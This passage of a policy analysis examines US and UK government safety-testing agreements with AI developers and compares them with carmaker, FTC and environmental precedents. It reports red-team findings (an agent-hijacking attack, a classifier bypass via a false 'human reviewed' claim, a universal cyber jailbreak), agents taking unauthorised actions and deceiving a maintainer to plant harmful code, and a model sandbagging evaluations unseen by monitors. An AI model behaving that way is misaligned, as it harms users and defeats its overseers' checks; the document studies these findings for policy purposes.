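Rules that apply after release can be harder for open-weight developers to follow than rules that apply before it. They can give testers a model in advance as easily as other developers can, but they lose control of it once people download it. The Paris call's promise about shutting systems down is therefore much harder for Mistral to keep than for OpenAI, even though both signed it. Mistral could switch off a model on its own servers but not a copy running on a customer's servers.

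The August framework exempts open-weight developers, so they avoid these difficulties. The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. It also lets a company avoid the review by publishing a model's weights. As Nolan noted, it leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that most worry Washington, although their developers probably would not have joined a voluntary American review anyway.

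A fairer arrangement would require the same tests before release for models of similar capability, whatever the developer's size, and the government could pay more of the cost for small firms. Duties after release would depend on what the developer can still control. The exemption for cheaper products already helps many small firms, but under the reported terms it would not cover a start-up that builds a state-of-the-art closed model.

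### Documents that would allow a comparison

The most useful documents would be the two original MOUs from 2024 and the five agreements in force after May 2026. Comparing them would show what CAISI changed for OpenAI and Anthropic and whether the later signatories got different terms. A reader would also need any side letters, including anything Anthropic and the Commerce Department put in writing when the government lifted the export controls.

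Checking what happened to OpenAI's request to the Pentagon would require the OpenAI and xAI contracts, with later amendments, and the last offer Anthropic rejected. If the three texts matched, Lewin's account would be right. The contracts other companies signed in the spring would show whether the Pentagon later offered everyone the same terms.

Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has asked the White House to publish the August framework, and that a coalition from the left and right also wants it published. Publication would let a small developer see the rules before deciding whether to take part, but it would not show how officials apply them. For that, the government would also have to publish a log of each model it reviewed, when the review began and ended, and what it asked the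 developer to change. The log would not have to reveal secrets about the models.

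## Do the agreements change what developers do?

If a developer signs a safety agreement and changes nothing, its rivals have no new standard to match. They can also sign and change nothing, or refuse without falling behind on safety. But if testing under the agreement makes the developer's products safer, a rival that refuses to sign has to find the same kinds of flaws by itself or risk criminals finding them first.

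Government testers have found serious flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products, and both companies fixed them. It is harder to show that the fixes depended on the agreements, because developers without an American agreement also use outside testers.

### What the testers found

CAISI counted more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but that number is little evidence of their effect. NIST wrote that the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", but it didn't report how many evaluations took place before release or how many led a developer to change something.

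OpenAI and Anthropic gave much more detail on 12 September 2025, when each published an account of its work with CAISI and UK AISI. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI had early access to the product but attacked the version OpenAI had already released.

At first the vulnerabilities seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. CAISI then combined the vulnerabilities with a method of hijacking the AI agent itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

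UK AISI spent longer on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Its testers attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers tried again, from May 2025 through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded by changing its software, how it enforced its policies, or how it trained its classifiers (smaller models that look for dangerous material). By the end, UK AISI considered the safeguards much stronger. Getting past all of them took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably have got a real attacker banned.

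Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its classifiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one early weakness that let harmful material through if the text falsely claimed that a human had reviewed it. Anthropic patched this weakness. The testers also developed a general way to disguise harmful exchanges, and Anthropic redesigned its safeguards in response because a patch would have left similar attacks possible. The redesign is the most substantial change that either company describes.

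Both companies chose what to publish, and NIST cited their posts as evidence of CAISI's success, so everyone involved had a reason to present the work favourably. Still, the accounts are specific and include some embarrassing flaws, which makes them more credible. The companies might have found the flaws without government help, since OpenAI's biological safeguards also went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing and Anthropic pays outside researchers who report weaknesses.

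The results from 2026 are more mixed. UK AISI found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The finding led OpenAI to update the safeguards several times. A configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking how well the final version worked, and no other government tester confirmed that the changes were enough.

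Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, describes another case. UK AISI ran cyber tests in which agents had internet access and the developers' cyber safeguards were turned off. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of the 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of those actions. One agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project, using invented identities to win over a maintainer, but a human rejected it. Anthropic acknowledged failures in its security controls and the model's behaviour. It paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring as part of a wider review.

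Anthropic later reported severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. UK AISI's findings may have contributed to the drop, but Anthropic was still reviewing the institute's transcripts when it released Mythos 5.1.

### Did testing change a release?

A developer usually gives up much less by fixing a safeguard than by postponing a flagship model. The table therefore separates changes that followed government tests from changes that a company or the White House made for other reasons.

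| Product | What changed | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | OpenAI fixed two vulnerabilities after release | CAISI's tests |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, 2025 | OpenAI strengthened its biological safeguards before and after release | UK AISI's tests |
| Claude models, 2025 | Anthropic redesigned its safeguards | Tests by CAISI and UK AISI |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | OpenAI updated its cyber safeguards | UK AISI's tests |
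| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations | Anthropic's own judgement |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic switched both off | Export controls, after Amazon's report |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | OpenAI limited the first release to about 20 companies | A White House request |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI restricted its early use inside the company | OpenAI's own assessment |

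Neither company's 2025 account mentions a postponed launch. OpenAI could fix the problems CAISI found in a day, so it didn't need to withdraw ChatGPT Agent. A test can be useful without delaying a launch, but these cases don't show what a company would do if the only good fix were to wait several months.

GPT-5.6 is the closest example of a release that changed because of testing under an agreement. Officials had been examining the model for about a month when the White House asked OpenAI to limit it. If CAISI's results influenced that request, the agreement helped delay the wider release by 13 days. But the White House offices that made the request didn't need a CAISI agreement to do so, and they may have relied on what OpenAI had told them.

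GPT-6 Astra is a clearer case of a company acting on its own assessment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a technical report on the model's abilities and safeguards, says the company decided during development that Astra might reach its "Critical" level for cyber capability. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's own rules then required safeguards even for internal use. The company paused work that didn't meet this requirement and at first limited staff access to the model.

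UK AISI also tested Astra before release. The card's opening safety overview credits "internal and external jailbreak testing" but doesn't name the institute or show what its tests contributed. Anthropic gives more detail about one outside tester in its system card for Fable 5.1, which shares an underlying model with Mythos 5.1. It says the findings of METR, an AI evaluation group, were consistent with Anthropic's own view that the model posed a low risk in automated AI research.

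A developer could also have quietly delayed a launch after a bad test result. It would have a commercial reason to keep that secret, and CAISI's agreements may prohibit the testers from disclosing it.

### Do companies keep voluntary promises?

The 2023 White House commitments were a joint pledge, but they are a useful test because many companies accepted the same text. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments, including outside testing, information sharing and protection of model weights (a model's trained parameters) from theft.

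Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in material the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed in 75.6% of the 480 cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of them scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that is impossible with eleven zeros and no score above 66.7%.)

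A zero means only that the researchers found too little public evidence. A company might protect its models well but choose not to explain how, and most of the commitments didn't require publication. The scoring could also be too lenient. Several companies passed the indicators on labelling AI-generated images and sound because they didn't make models that produced either.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the indicator for sharing information with the government, both because of their MOUs with the US AI Safety Institute. Counting an agreement as good conduct makes the study less useful for testing whether agreements improve conduct. The table therefore recalculates the six highest scores without that indicator.

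| Developer | US agreement by December 2024 | Score on all 30 indicators | Score without the government indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | 25 (83.3%) | 24 of 29 (82.8%) |
| Anthropic | Yes | 24 (80.0%) | 23 of 29 (79.3%) |
| Google | No | 23 (76.7%) | 23 of 29 (79.3%) |
| Microsoft | No | 22 (73.3%) | 22 of 29 (75.9%) |
| Amazon | No | 20 (66.7%) | 20 of 29 (69.0%) |
| Meta | No | 20 (66.7%) | 20 of 29 (69.0%) |

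Anthropic's lead over Google disappears, and OpenAI stays ahead by only one indicator. The agreements were only four months old at the evidence cutoff, so the scores mostly reflect what the companies were already doing.

Wang and colleagues found a similar problem with the pledge. Companies that accepted it in July 2023 scored an average of 69%, compared with 45% for those that joined that September. Both groups had more than 15 months to comply before the scoring, so the researchers suspected that the first group's practices were closer to the commitments before they signed. Safety agreements may likewise attract developers that already welcome outside testers.

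### Signatories and other developers since 2024

For about 20 months before May 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had announced agreements with the US institute, which allows a rough comparison between those two and Google, Microsoft, xAI and Meta.

**Outside testing before release.** Both signatories used government and private testers. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists CAISI, UK AISI and METR among its outside evaluators. Google DeepMind also worked with UK AISI and hired several private firms to test Gemini 3 without an American agreement, so such an agreement was not necessary for serious outside testing. Meta has described its own testing programme, but this is weaker evidence because Meta controls the programme.

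The signatories stand out for the depth of access they have described. OpenAI let UK AISI read the reasoning of its internal safety monitors, and Anthropic gave government testers live scores from its classifiers. Both also provided models without the usual safeguards. However, neither company's published British MOU required this access, so the wording of an agreement alone can't explain it.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish system cards. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that Simula, a Norwegian research centre, compared cards from all three for transparency and verifiability. Meta published a risk assessment of Muse Wonder in October 2026, although it had not confirmed a CAISI agreement. A developer evidently doesn't need to sign with CAISI to publish a safety report, though a signatory's report may contain more results from government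 tests.

It is impossible to tell whether signatories give government testers more time than other developers do, because there are no comparable figures from Google, Microsoft, xAI and Meta. OpenAI's work with UK AISI in 2025 lasted about three months. Anthropic reported daily contact with government testers during critical phases but didn't say how long the work lasted overall.

Even a clear difference wouldn't prove that signing caused it. The signatories chose to sign, and there were other developments in the same period, including the European code of practice, California's SB 53 and the alarm over Mythos. A company's models may also need more testing as they become more capable.

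A successful agreement could narrow the difference between signatories and other developers. If CAISI's tests led OpenAI to build a better safeguard and Google copied it, both companies would look equally careful. Comparing the two groups would then miss the agreement's effect on the rival's behaviour.

### Nothing happens to a company that ignores the results

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* uses a common definition of accountability, under which someone must be able to observe a company's conduct, make the company justify it, and impose consequences if the justification isn't good enough. CAISI's agreements help officials observe the models, but no penalty for ignoring a finding is publicly known. The documented fixes therefore mainly show that developers act when a remedy suits them, and most were small compared with delaying a model.

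A developer can also withhold its model from the government. In 2024 Politico reported that several developers had not given Britain the early access they had promised. Access had improved considerably by 2025, when both OpenAI and Anthropic were showing UK AISI unreleased safeguards and a missed test had become unusual enough to make news.

The reasons for missing a test have changed too. Anthropic said it kept Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI in September 2026 because only American organisations had access. But Ticong pointed out that access to Mythos 5 had been limited in the same way, and UK AISI was still allowed to test it. British officials saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift", according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

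ITPro reported that the White House's request later that month to hold back models from British testers covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September. The White House reversed its position in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Britain had not needed to persuade Washington in 2024, when access depended on persuading the companies.

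Testing after release is still worthwhile, as CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent showed. But by then customers and attackers may already be using the product, and the developer has less reason to make an expensive change.

### CAISI's resources and independence

CAISI's $10 million a year has to pay for tests of several companies' models, and those tests are becoming harder. In the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate AI agents, says older methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. Testers now have to examine every step, because an agent can make a serious mistake on the way to a correct answer. Kapoor says there is still no standard process for this.

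Models can also make the tests less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without its monitors noticing. OpenAI had set up adversarial conditions that pushed the model to evade monitoring, so the finding doesn't show that Astra would do this unprompted. But a small institute that relies on a developer's tools could miss such behaviour.

Leadership has also been unstable. After officials forced out Collin Burns in April 2026, Chris Fall ran CAISI for a few months and resigned. The head of NIST has since also served as CAISI's acting director. Testers can keep working without a permanent director, but an acting one probably has a harder time defending CAISI's budget or insisting on access that a company doesn't want to give.

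In June 2026 administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the new executive order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carried the Wall Street Journal's report, says officials had also told CAISI to take down its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI kept testing models internally. Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over evaluations. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and CAISI had still not resumed publishing them in November.

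A developer can still fix a flaw that CAISI reports privately, so the halt in publication doesn't necessarily make its own products less safe. Rivals lose more because, without published results, a company that hasn't signed can't learn which attacks worked on OpenAI's models or check its own products for the same weaknesses. Customers can't compare the products either, which reduces the commercial pressure to match a competitor's safeguards.

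Another concern is that CAISI's leaders have been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, thought the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that called for secrecy, at the expense of privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. A developer in a dispute with the White House might also be less frank with testers if it thought the White House would see the results, and Anthropic's experience in 2026 would give it good reason to worry.

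Supporters of CAISI's closer relationship with the White House reasonably think it could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House can also act on a test result, which CAISI can't do alone. It persuaded OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 within days, and a developer may take a test more seriously if the testers have the president's attention. The closer relationship might be an improvement if the findings were public and the staff had secure jobs.

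CAISI has moved closer to the White House but has not so far gained the benefits. Its budget was still $10 million in November. The June order gave much of the new work to security agencies, and a White House memorandum on national security that month left CAISI out of its section on AI threats. OpenAI had urged officials to preserve CAISI's role and give it more resources, so at least one signatory didn't think a weak tester served its interests.

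Private testers could fill part of the gap, but companies can limit their access or stop hiring them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a technology and civil rights nonprofit, questioned what role government testing would play if the largest companies also set up their own evaluation systems. One answer is that CAISI can test different companies' models without depending on any of them for income, though this is valuable only if it can publish or act on an unfavourable result.

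### What disclosure would settle the matter

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did and whether they would have done it anyway. For a testing agreement, the report could list each serious finding, when the testers reported it, when the developer fixed it and whether the testers confirmed that the fix worked. It could describe flaws in general terms, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, to limit what attackers could learn.

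The planned launch date would be just as useful. If a company recorded it privately with an auditor before testing began, the auditor could later confirm whether the launch had moved, and whether the cause was a government test, the company's own results, or an ordinary engineering problem.

Google, Microsoft and xAI could provide the best test of whether signing an agreement changes what a developer does. Each released models before and after its agreement of May 2026, so researchers could compare how long outside testers had with each model, how much access they got and how many serious flaws the company fixed before launch. The June order came only four weeks later, so its effects are hard to separate from those of the agreements. Records of requests that CAISI made under the agreements before 2 June would help, especially if a company gave testers something it had previously refused to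 provide.

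## What happened in other industries

California's emissions agreements with individual carmakers, the privacy settlements of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and voluntary programmes to cut pollution all have longer records than the AI agreements. In these cases, rivals seldom followed the first companies because of their example alone, and were more likely to follow when a regulator could make it expensive not to.

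### California's agreements with carmakers

California can set stricter limits on car emissions than the rest of the United States if the federal government grants it a waiver, and other states may then copy its limits. For years, a car that met the federal greenhouse gas standard also counted as meeting California's. According to its timeline of the dispute, the California Air Resources Board (CARB) voted in September 2018 to end that arrangement if the federal standard was weakened, as the Trump administration was planning to do. Carmakers then faced the prospect of one standard in California and the states that copied it, and a looser one elsewhere.

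On 25 July 2019, California's regulator, CARB, announced that Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen had accepted a compromise (*California and major automakers reach groundbreaking framework agreement on clean emission standards*). The companies would cut emissions by 3.7% a year over five years, instead of the 4.7% a year over four years in the existing federal plan, for about the same total cut, 17%. The target would cover all the cars they sold in the United States, and they would not challenge California's authority. In return, CARB would treat them as complying with its own rules. Governor Gavin Newsom called on the rest of the industry to join.

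The framework became a set of separate contracts on 17 August 2020. BMW's contract, CARB's *Settlement Agreement* (2020), is 48 pages long without its appendices and far more exact than any published AI memorandum. Its main terms were:

- **Targets.** Each car had a limit based on its size. For the smallest cars, the limit fell from 157 grams per mile in model year 2021 to 130 in 2026. BMW's whole national fleet had to meet the average.
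- **Electric cars.** Each one counted as two cars until 2024 and as fewer after that, up to a cap on the total benefit.
- **Credits.** A company that beat its target earned credits. BMW could trade these only with carmakers that had signed a similar agreement, though it could also buy credits from companies that made only zero-emission cars.
- **Rivals' terms.** If CARB gave another carmaker a better deal, BMW could switch to the better terms or leave.
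- **Enforcement.** If BMW missed its target and could not make up the shortfall, it had to propose a remedy, such as paying into a fund for cleaner vehicles. Either side could take a dispute to court.
- **Early end.** The contract would end if the national standard became at least as strict.

The term on rivals' deals was a most-favoured clause, which entitles a signatory to any better terms a rival gets, so BMW did not have to worry that Toyota would gain an advantage by holding out for an easier target. The rule on credits could help the agreement grow, because each new signatory would be another company to trade with. But each contract also had a confidential appendix on the company's plans for electric cars, so a rival could not see everything BMW had promised.

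### Which carmakers followed

The four original companies sold about 30% of new cars and light trucks in the United States, according to the research firm Rhodium Group. Rhodium estimated that the deal could achieve nearly as much as the Obama-era standards if more companies signed. Only Volvo signed in the next 13 months. On 28 October 2019, 15 carmakers and the national dealers' association joined the federal government's side in a lawsuit over California's authority.

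| Carmaker | Position in October 2019 | What it did later |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, Honda, BMW, Volkswagen | Had accepted California's framework | Signed contracts in August 2020 |
| Volvo | Had not joined the framework | Signed a contract in August 2020 |
| General Motors (GM) | Backed the federal government | Withdrew in November 2020 and later recognised California's authority |
| Nissan | Backed the federal government | Withdrew after the 2020 election |
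| Toyota | Backed the federal government | Withdrew in February 2021 |
| Fiat Chrysler, part of Stellantis since 2021 | Backed the federal government | Withdrew in February 2021 and signed with California in March 2024 |

California tried to make opposition expensive. From January 2020, its agencies could buy vehicles only from carmakers that recognised CARB's authority, under the California Department of General Services' *Vehicle Manufacturer Purchasing Restrictions* (2019). But the state had bought only $58.6 million of GM vehicles between 2016 and 2018, according to CarSifu's *California to stop buying GM, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler vehicles*. That was very little for a company of GM's size, and GM stayed on the federal side for most of 2020.

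General Motors stopped backing the Trump administration in the lawsuit over California's emissions rules about three weeks after Joe Biden won the presidential election. WBUR's *GM Reverses Support Of Trump Lawsuit Seeking To End California's Right* (2020) reported that GM also urged Toyota and Fiat Chrysler to switch sides. They and the other remaining carmakers withdrew on 2 February 2021, "in a gesture of good faith", according to Bloomberg Law's *Stellantis, Toyota End Backing of Trump-Era Fight on Emissions* (2021).

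The election explains the timing of these companies' move much better than the terms of California's framework, which had been public for more than a year by then. A Biden administration was likely to restore California's waiver, which would let CARB enforce its standards against every carmaker. The carmakers that dropped the lawsuit still did not sign California's agreement at once. Most of them became subject to similar targets through a 2022 federal rule, which required an average of about 49 miles per gallon by 2026. The 2019 deal, which set a target of about 50, was widely seen as the model for that rule, according to Transport Topics' *Stellantis Petitions to Void California Emissions Agreement*.

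Stellantis is the clearest example of a rival that wanted to sign because its competitors had. California counted the signatories' sales nationwide but Stellantis's only in the 14 states that used the California rules. Stellantis therefore had to sell enough clean cars in those states, and a spokesperson said too many of its electric vehicles were sitting unsold in California. The company had applied to join in 2021 and been "barred", according to its petition, which The Drive quoted.

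In December 2023 Stellantis asked a state agency to cancel its rivals' deal with the California Air Resources Board (CARB), complaining of "competitive disadvantages arising from our continuing exclusion" (Stellantis, 2023). Its lawyers accused CARB of sorting carmakers by whether they had publicly agreed with it. *Stellantis Complaint Challenges Autonomy of CARB* (Kiley, 2023) reports CARB's reply that the agreements were simply legal settlements. Kiley also wrote that Stellantis had chosen not to seek a deal, which contradicts both the petition and Reuters.

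The agency declined the petition, and CARB and Stellantis announced an agreement on 19 March 2024. WardsAuto's *Stellantis Agrees to Stick With California Clean-Air Regulations* (2024) reports that CARB called it identical to the original framework. But Stellantis also promised to follow California's rules on zero-emission sales until 2030, even if a court or the federal government blocked them, and to spend $10 million on public charging, according to CARB's *California announces partnership with Stellantis to further emissions reductions*. The earlier signatories had made confidential promises of their own, so it is impossible to tell whether Stellantis had to promise more because it signed late.

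### The antitrust investigations

The Justice Department also opened a preliminary antitrust investigation into the four original signatories on 22 August 2019, the day after President Trump attacked their deal on Twitter. The department's Office of the Inspector General later reviewed this decision. Its *Preliminary Review of Allegations* (2024) found that officials had been discussing the deal since 30 July and that staff lawyers had drafted an analysis by 6 August, before Trump's posts.

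Some details still looked bad. A staff lawyer had less than two hours to turn the draft into a formal basis for an investigation. An official who worked on environmental cases had emailed the antitrust division about Democrats' attempts to get more carmakers to join, and asked whether the division could send subpoenas. Antitrust officials disowned these emails, and the Inspector General found too little evidence of improper political influence to widen the review.

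The case depended on whether the four companies had made an agreement with each other. The U.S. Department of Justice (2020) told a senator in a letter that it had never sought to investigate deals between a single carmaker and the state. The 2019 announcement had looked like a joint deal because all four companies signed the same document. Each then stated that it had no agreement with the others, and the department closed the investigation in January 2020.

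The Washington Examiner reported that Democrats suspected the investigation was really meant to deter other carmakers from joining. It could have had that effect whatever its aim, because any carmaker thinking of signing in autumn 2019 had to consider that it might be investigated too.

Truck makers fared worse. In July 2023 they and their trade association signed the Clean Truck Partnership, a joint agreement with the California Air Resources Board. The Federal Trade Commission investigated it as a possible breach of competition law. It closed the case on 12 August 2025, after the manufacturers acknowledged that the agreement was unenforceable (Nelson Mullins, *FTC Closes Antitrust Investigation Into Pact Between Truck OEMs and California Regulators*, 2025) and promised not to sign any state agreement that fixes output or emissions and lets competitors enforce it (Mintz, *The Trump Administration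 Dismantles California's "Clean Truck Partnership"*, 2026).

A government that wants several AI developers to accept the same safety terms therefore probably runs less legal risk if it signs with each separately. But the Justice Department's letter is not a court ruling, and separate contracts would not protect companies that had secretly agreed on the terms among themselves.

### How privacy settlements guided other companies

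The FTC protects privacy mainly by enforcing a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It investigates one company at a time, and the company usually settles. The FTC then publishes a complaint, which describes what it thinks the company did wrong, and an order, which binds only that company and lists what it must do, often for the next 20 years.

In 2014 the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* that the US Federal Trade Commission's privacy settlements worked much like common law, the rules that judges build up case by case. The FTC had issued more than 170 privacy complaints since the late 1990s, and companies had settled nearly all of the cases, leaving very few court rulings. Privacy lawyers therefore studied the settlements to advise other companies on what the FTC was likely to object to. The early cases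 were mostly about companies that broke their own privacy policies. Later ones also covered practices such as careless data security, even where a company had made no specific promise.

Google settled with the FTC in 2011 and agreed to run a comprehensive privacy programme, with an outside assessment every two years for 20 years. Facebook and Myspace accepted similar terms in 2012 because the FTC had brought a case against each of them, not because they were copying Google. But other companies could see from these cases what a settlement would involve and what it would cost to break one. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 for breaking its settlement, and Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019.

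In a 2011 study based on interviews with leading corporate privacy officers, Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan also found that the prospect of FTC enforcement influenced how companies handled personal data. Neither study measured how many companies changed their practices, so the two are better evidence of what lawyers and privacy officers paid attention to than of how much safer personal data became.

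The main objection is that a settlement is not a precedent. A company may settle a case it could have won to avoid the expense and bad publicity, and no judge tests the FTC's reasoning. The Supreme Court noted in 1961 that negotiated settlements arise in circumstances too different for lawyers to cite them persuasively in a contested case. Gus Hurwitz, another law professor, argued in 2016 that the FTC's settlements on data security therefore lack what makes common law legitimate.

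Solove and Hartzog accepted that the FTC's settlements don't formally bind other companies, but they were describing how companies treat them in practice. A company that wants to avoid being the next target has good reason to read them anyway. Their lack of binding force matters more to a company that is willing to go to court. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC pursue the hotel group Wyndham over its data security. The court thought the FTC's past orders did little to show what the law specifically required, but that companies could learn from its complaints that similar practices might be illegal.

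Three years later, another appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical testing company. The order required a reasonable security programme but did not specify what the company had to do, so the court considered it unenforceable. A vague standard can therefore guide companies that want to cooperate, but courts may refuse to enforce it against a company that resists.

### Early and late joiners in voluntary programmes

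Researchers have also compared companies that joined voluntary environmental programmes with companies that didn't. The Climate Challenge programme, which ran in the second half of the 1990s, closely resembles the AI agreements because each participating electric utility made its own agreement with the US Department of Energy to limit greenhouse gases. Utilities could choose what they promised.

In 2010, Magali Delmas and Maria Montes-Sancho published a study of a voluntary programme to cut emissions, using data on more than 100 American utilities. They modelled which utilities joined and when, then compared changes in emissions, adjusting for the fact that companies had chosen whether to take part. Overall, participants did not cut their emissions significantly more than other utilities. But utilities that joined at the start made larger cuts than those that joined later, whose participation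 was often largely symbolic.

The early joiners had also faced more political pressure from their states and depended more on regulators' goodwill. The late joiners could share the programme's good reputation at less expense, a form of free-riding that the number of signatories alone would not reveal.

Responsible Care produced even weaker results. The American chemical industry's trade association started the programme in 1989, after the 1984 Bhopal disaster badly damaged the industry's reputation. Members had to adopt codes of good practice, but at first there were no outside checks and no real penalties for ignoring them. Andrew King and Michael Lenox published a study in 2000 of federal data on toxic emissions from thousands of chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They found that companies with dirtier plants were more likely to belong, and that members improved more slowly than non-members.

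Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a similar conclusion in 2013 with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that plants owned by Responsible Care members released about 16% more toxicity-weighted air pollution than they would have if their owners hadn't joined. Companies report these emissions themselves, and the program also covered matters the data don't measure, such as worker safety. Responsible Care was an industry pledge that no government was party to, so it is a better guide to the September accord than to CAISI's agreements.

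### When rivals followed

A regulator's power seems to have mattered most. The carmakers are a useful test because their rivals' deal was already public when the federal government revoked California's waiver in September 2019. Most of the industry opposed CARB while its power was in doubt, and the same companies stopped once the election made it likely that CARB would regain that power. Other things also changed, including GM's plans for electric cars, but they don't explain why so many companies changed position within three months. The FTC's power to bring a case similarly gave companies a reason to study settlements they had not signed.

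Published terms also helped, because they let a rival adjust without negotiating. A company that read the FTC's complaints could fix the same weakness in its own systems without telling the agency. But publication was not enough for Stellantis. The company said it knew the main terms and wanted to accept them, but CARB kept it from joining for more than two years. A government that wants rivals to follow also has to let them join, and Australia has taken a small step toward this by saying it is open to similar arrangements.

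A measurable standard makes it harder for a company to sign an agreement and then do nothing. Ford, BMW and CARB could all calculate whether the carmakers had met their targets. Responsible Care's codes had no common emissions target, so its members could adopt them while continuing to pollute. The FTC managed without precise numbers, but it had published well over a hundred examples of what it considered unacceptable.

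### Where AI differs

CAISI's agreements meet none of these conditions well. Their terms are secret, CAISI has published no standard that a developer must meet, and since it stopped publishing its assessments, rivals have had nothing like the FTC's complaints to study.

CAISI can't compel anyone, but other parts of the US government can. The export controls on Anthropic were far more sudden than anything CARB did to a carmaker. CARB also had a written standard, so a carmaker that refused to sign could roughly predict the consequences. An AI developer can't do this when it doesn't know what will provoke officials. This gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the White House, which may have little to do with accepting the same safety terms as its competitors.

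There are also far fewer AI developers than there were companies with privacy policies. The FTC could never have investigated every website, so it needed its settlements to influence companies it would never deal with. CAISI can contact each frontier developer directly, which makes it easier to reach the last one without an agreement and may explain why officials have not tried harder to publish terms that others could follow.

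AI products change much faster than cars. California could set limits for six model years in advance because carmakers plan that far ahead and a gram of carbon dioxide is the same in 2026 as in 2021. A test that was hard for the best AI models when OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements in August 2024 would reveal little about the models of late 2026, so a long-term agreement with fixed test scores would soon be out of date.

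An agreement could instead set targets for testing. It could require a developer to give testers at least 30 days with each major model, including a version without safeguards, and to fix serious flaws within a set time. These terms would be measurable and would still make sense when the models changed. But developers would need a reason to accept them, and the carmakers' record suggests that most would wait to see whether the government could insist.
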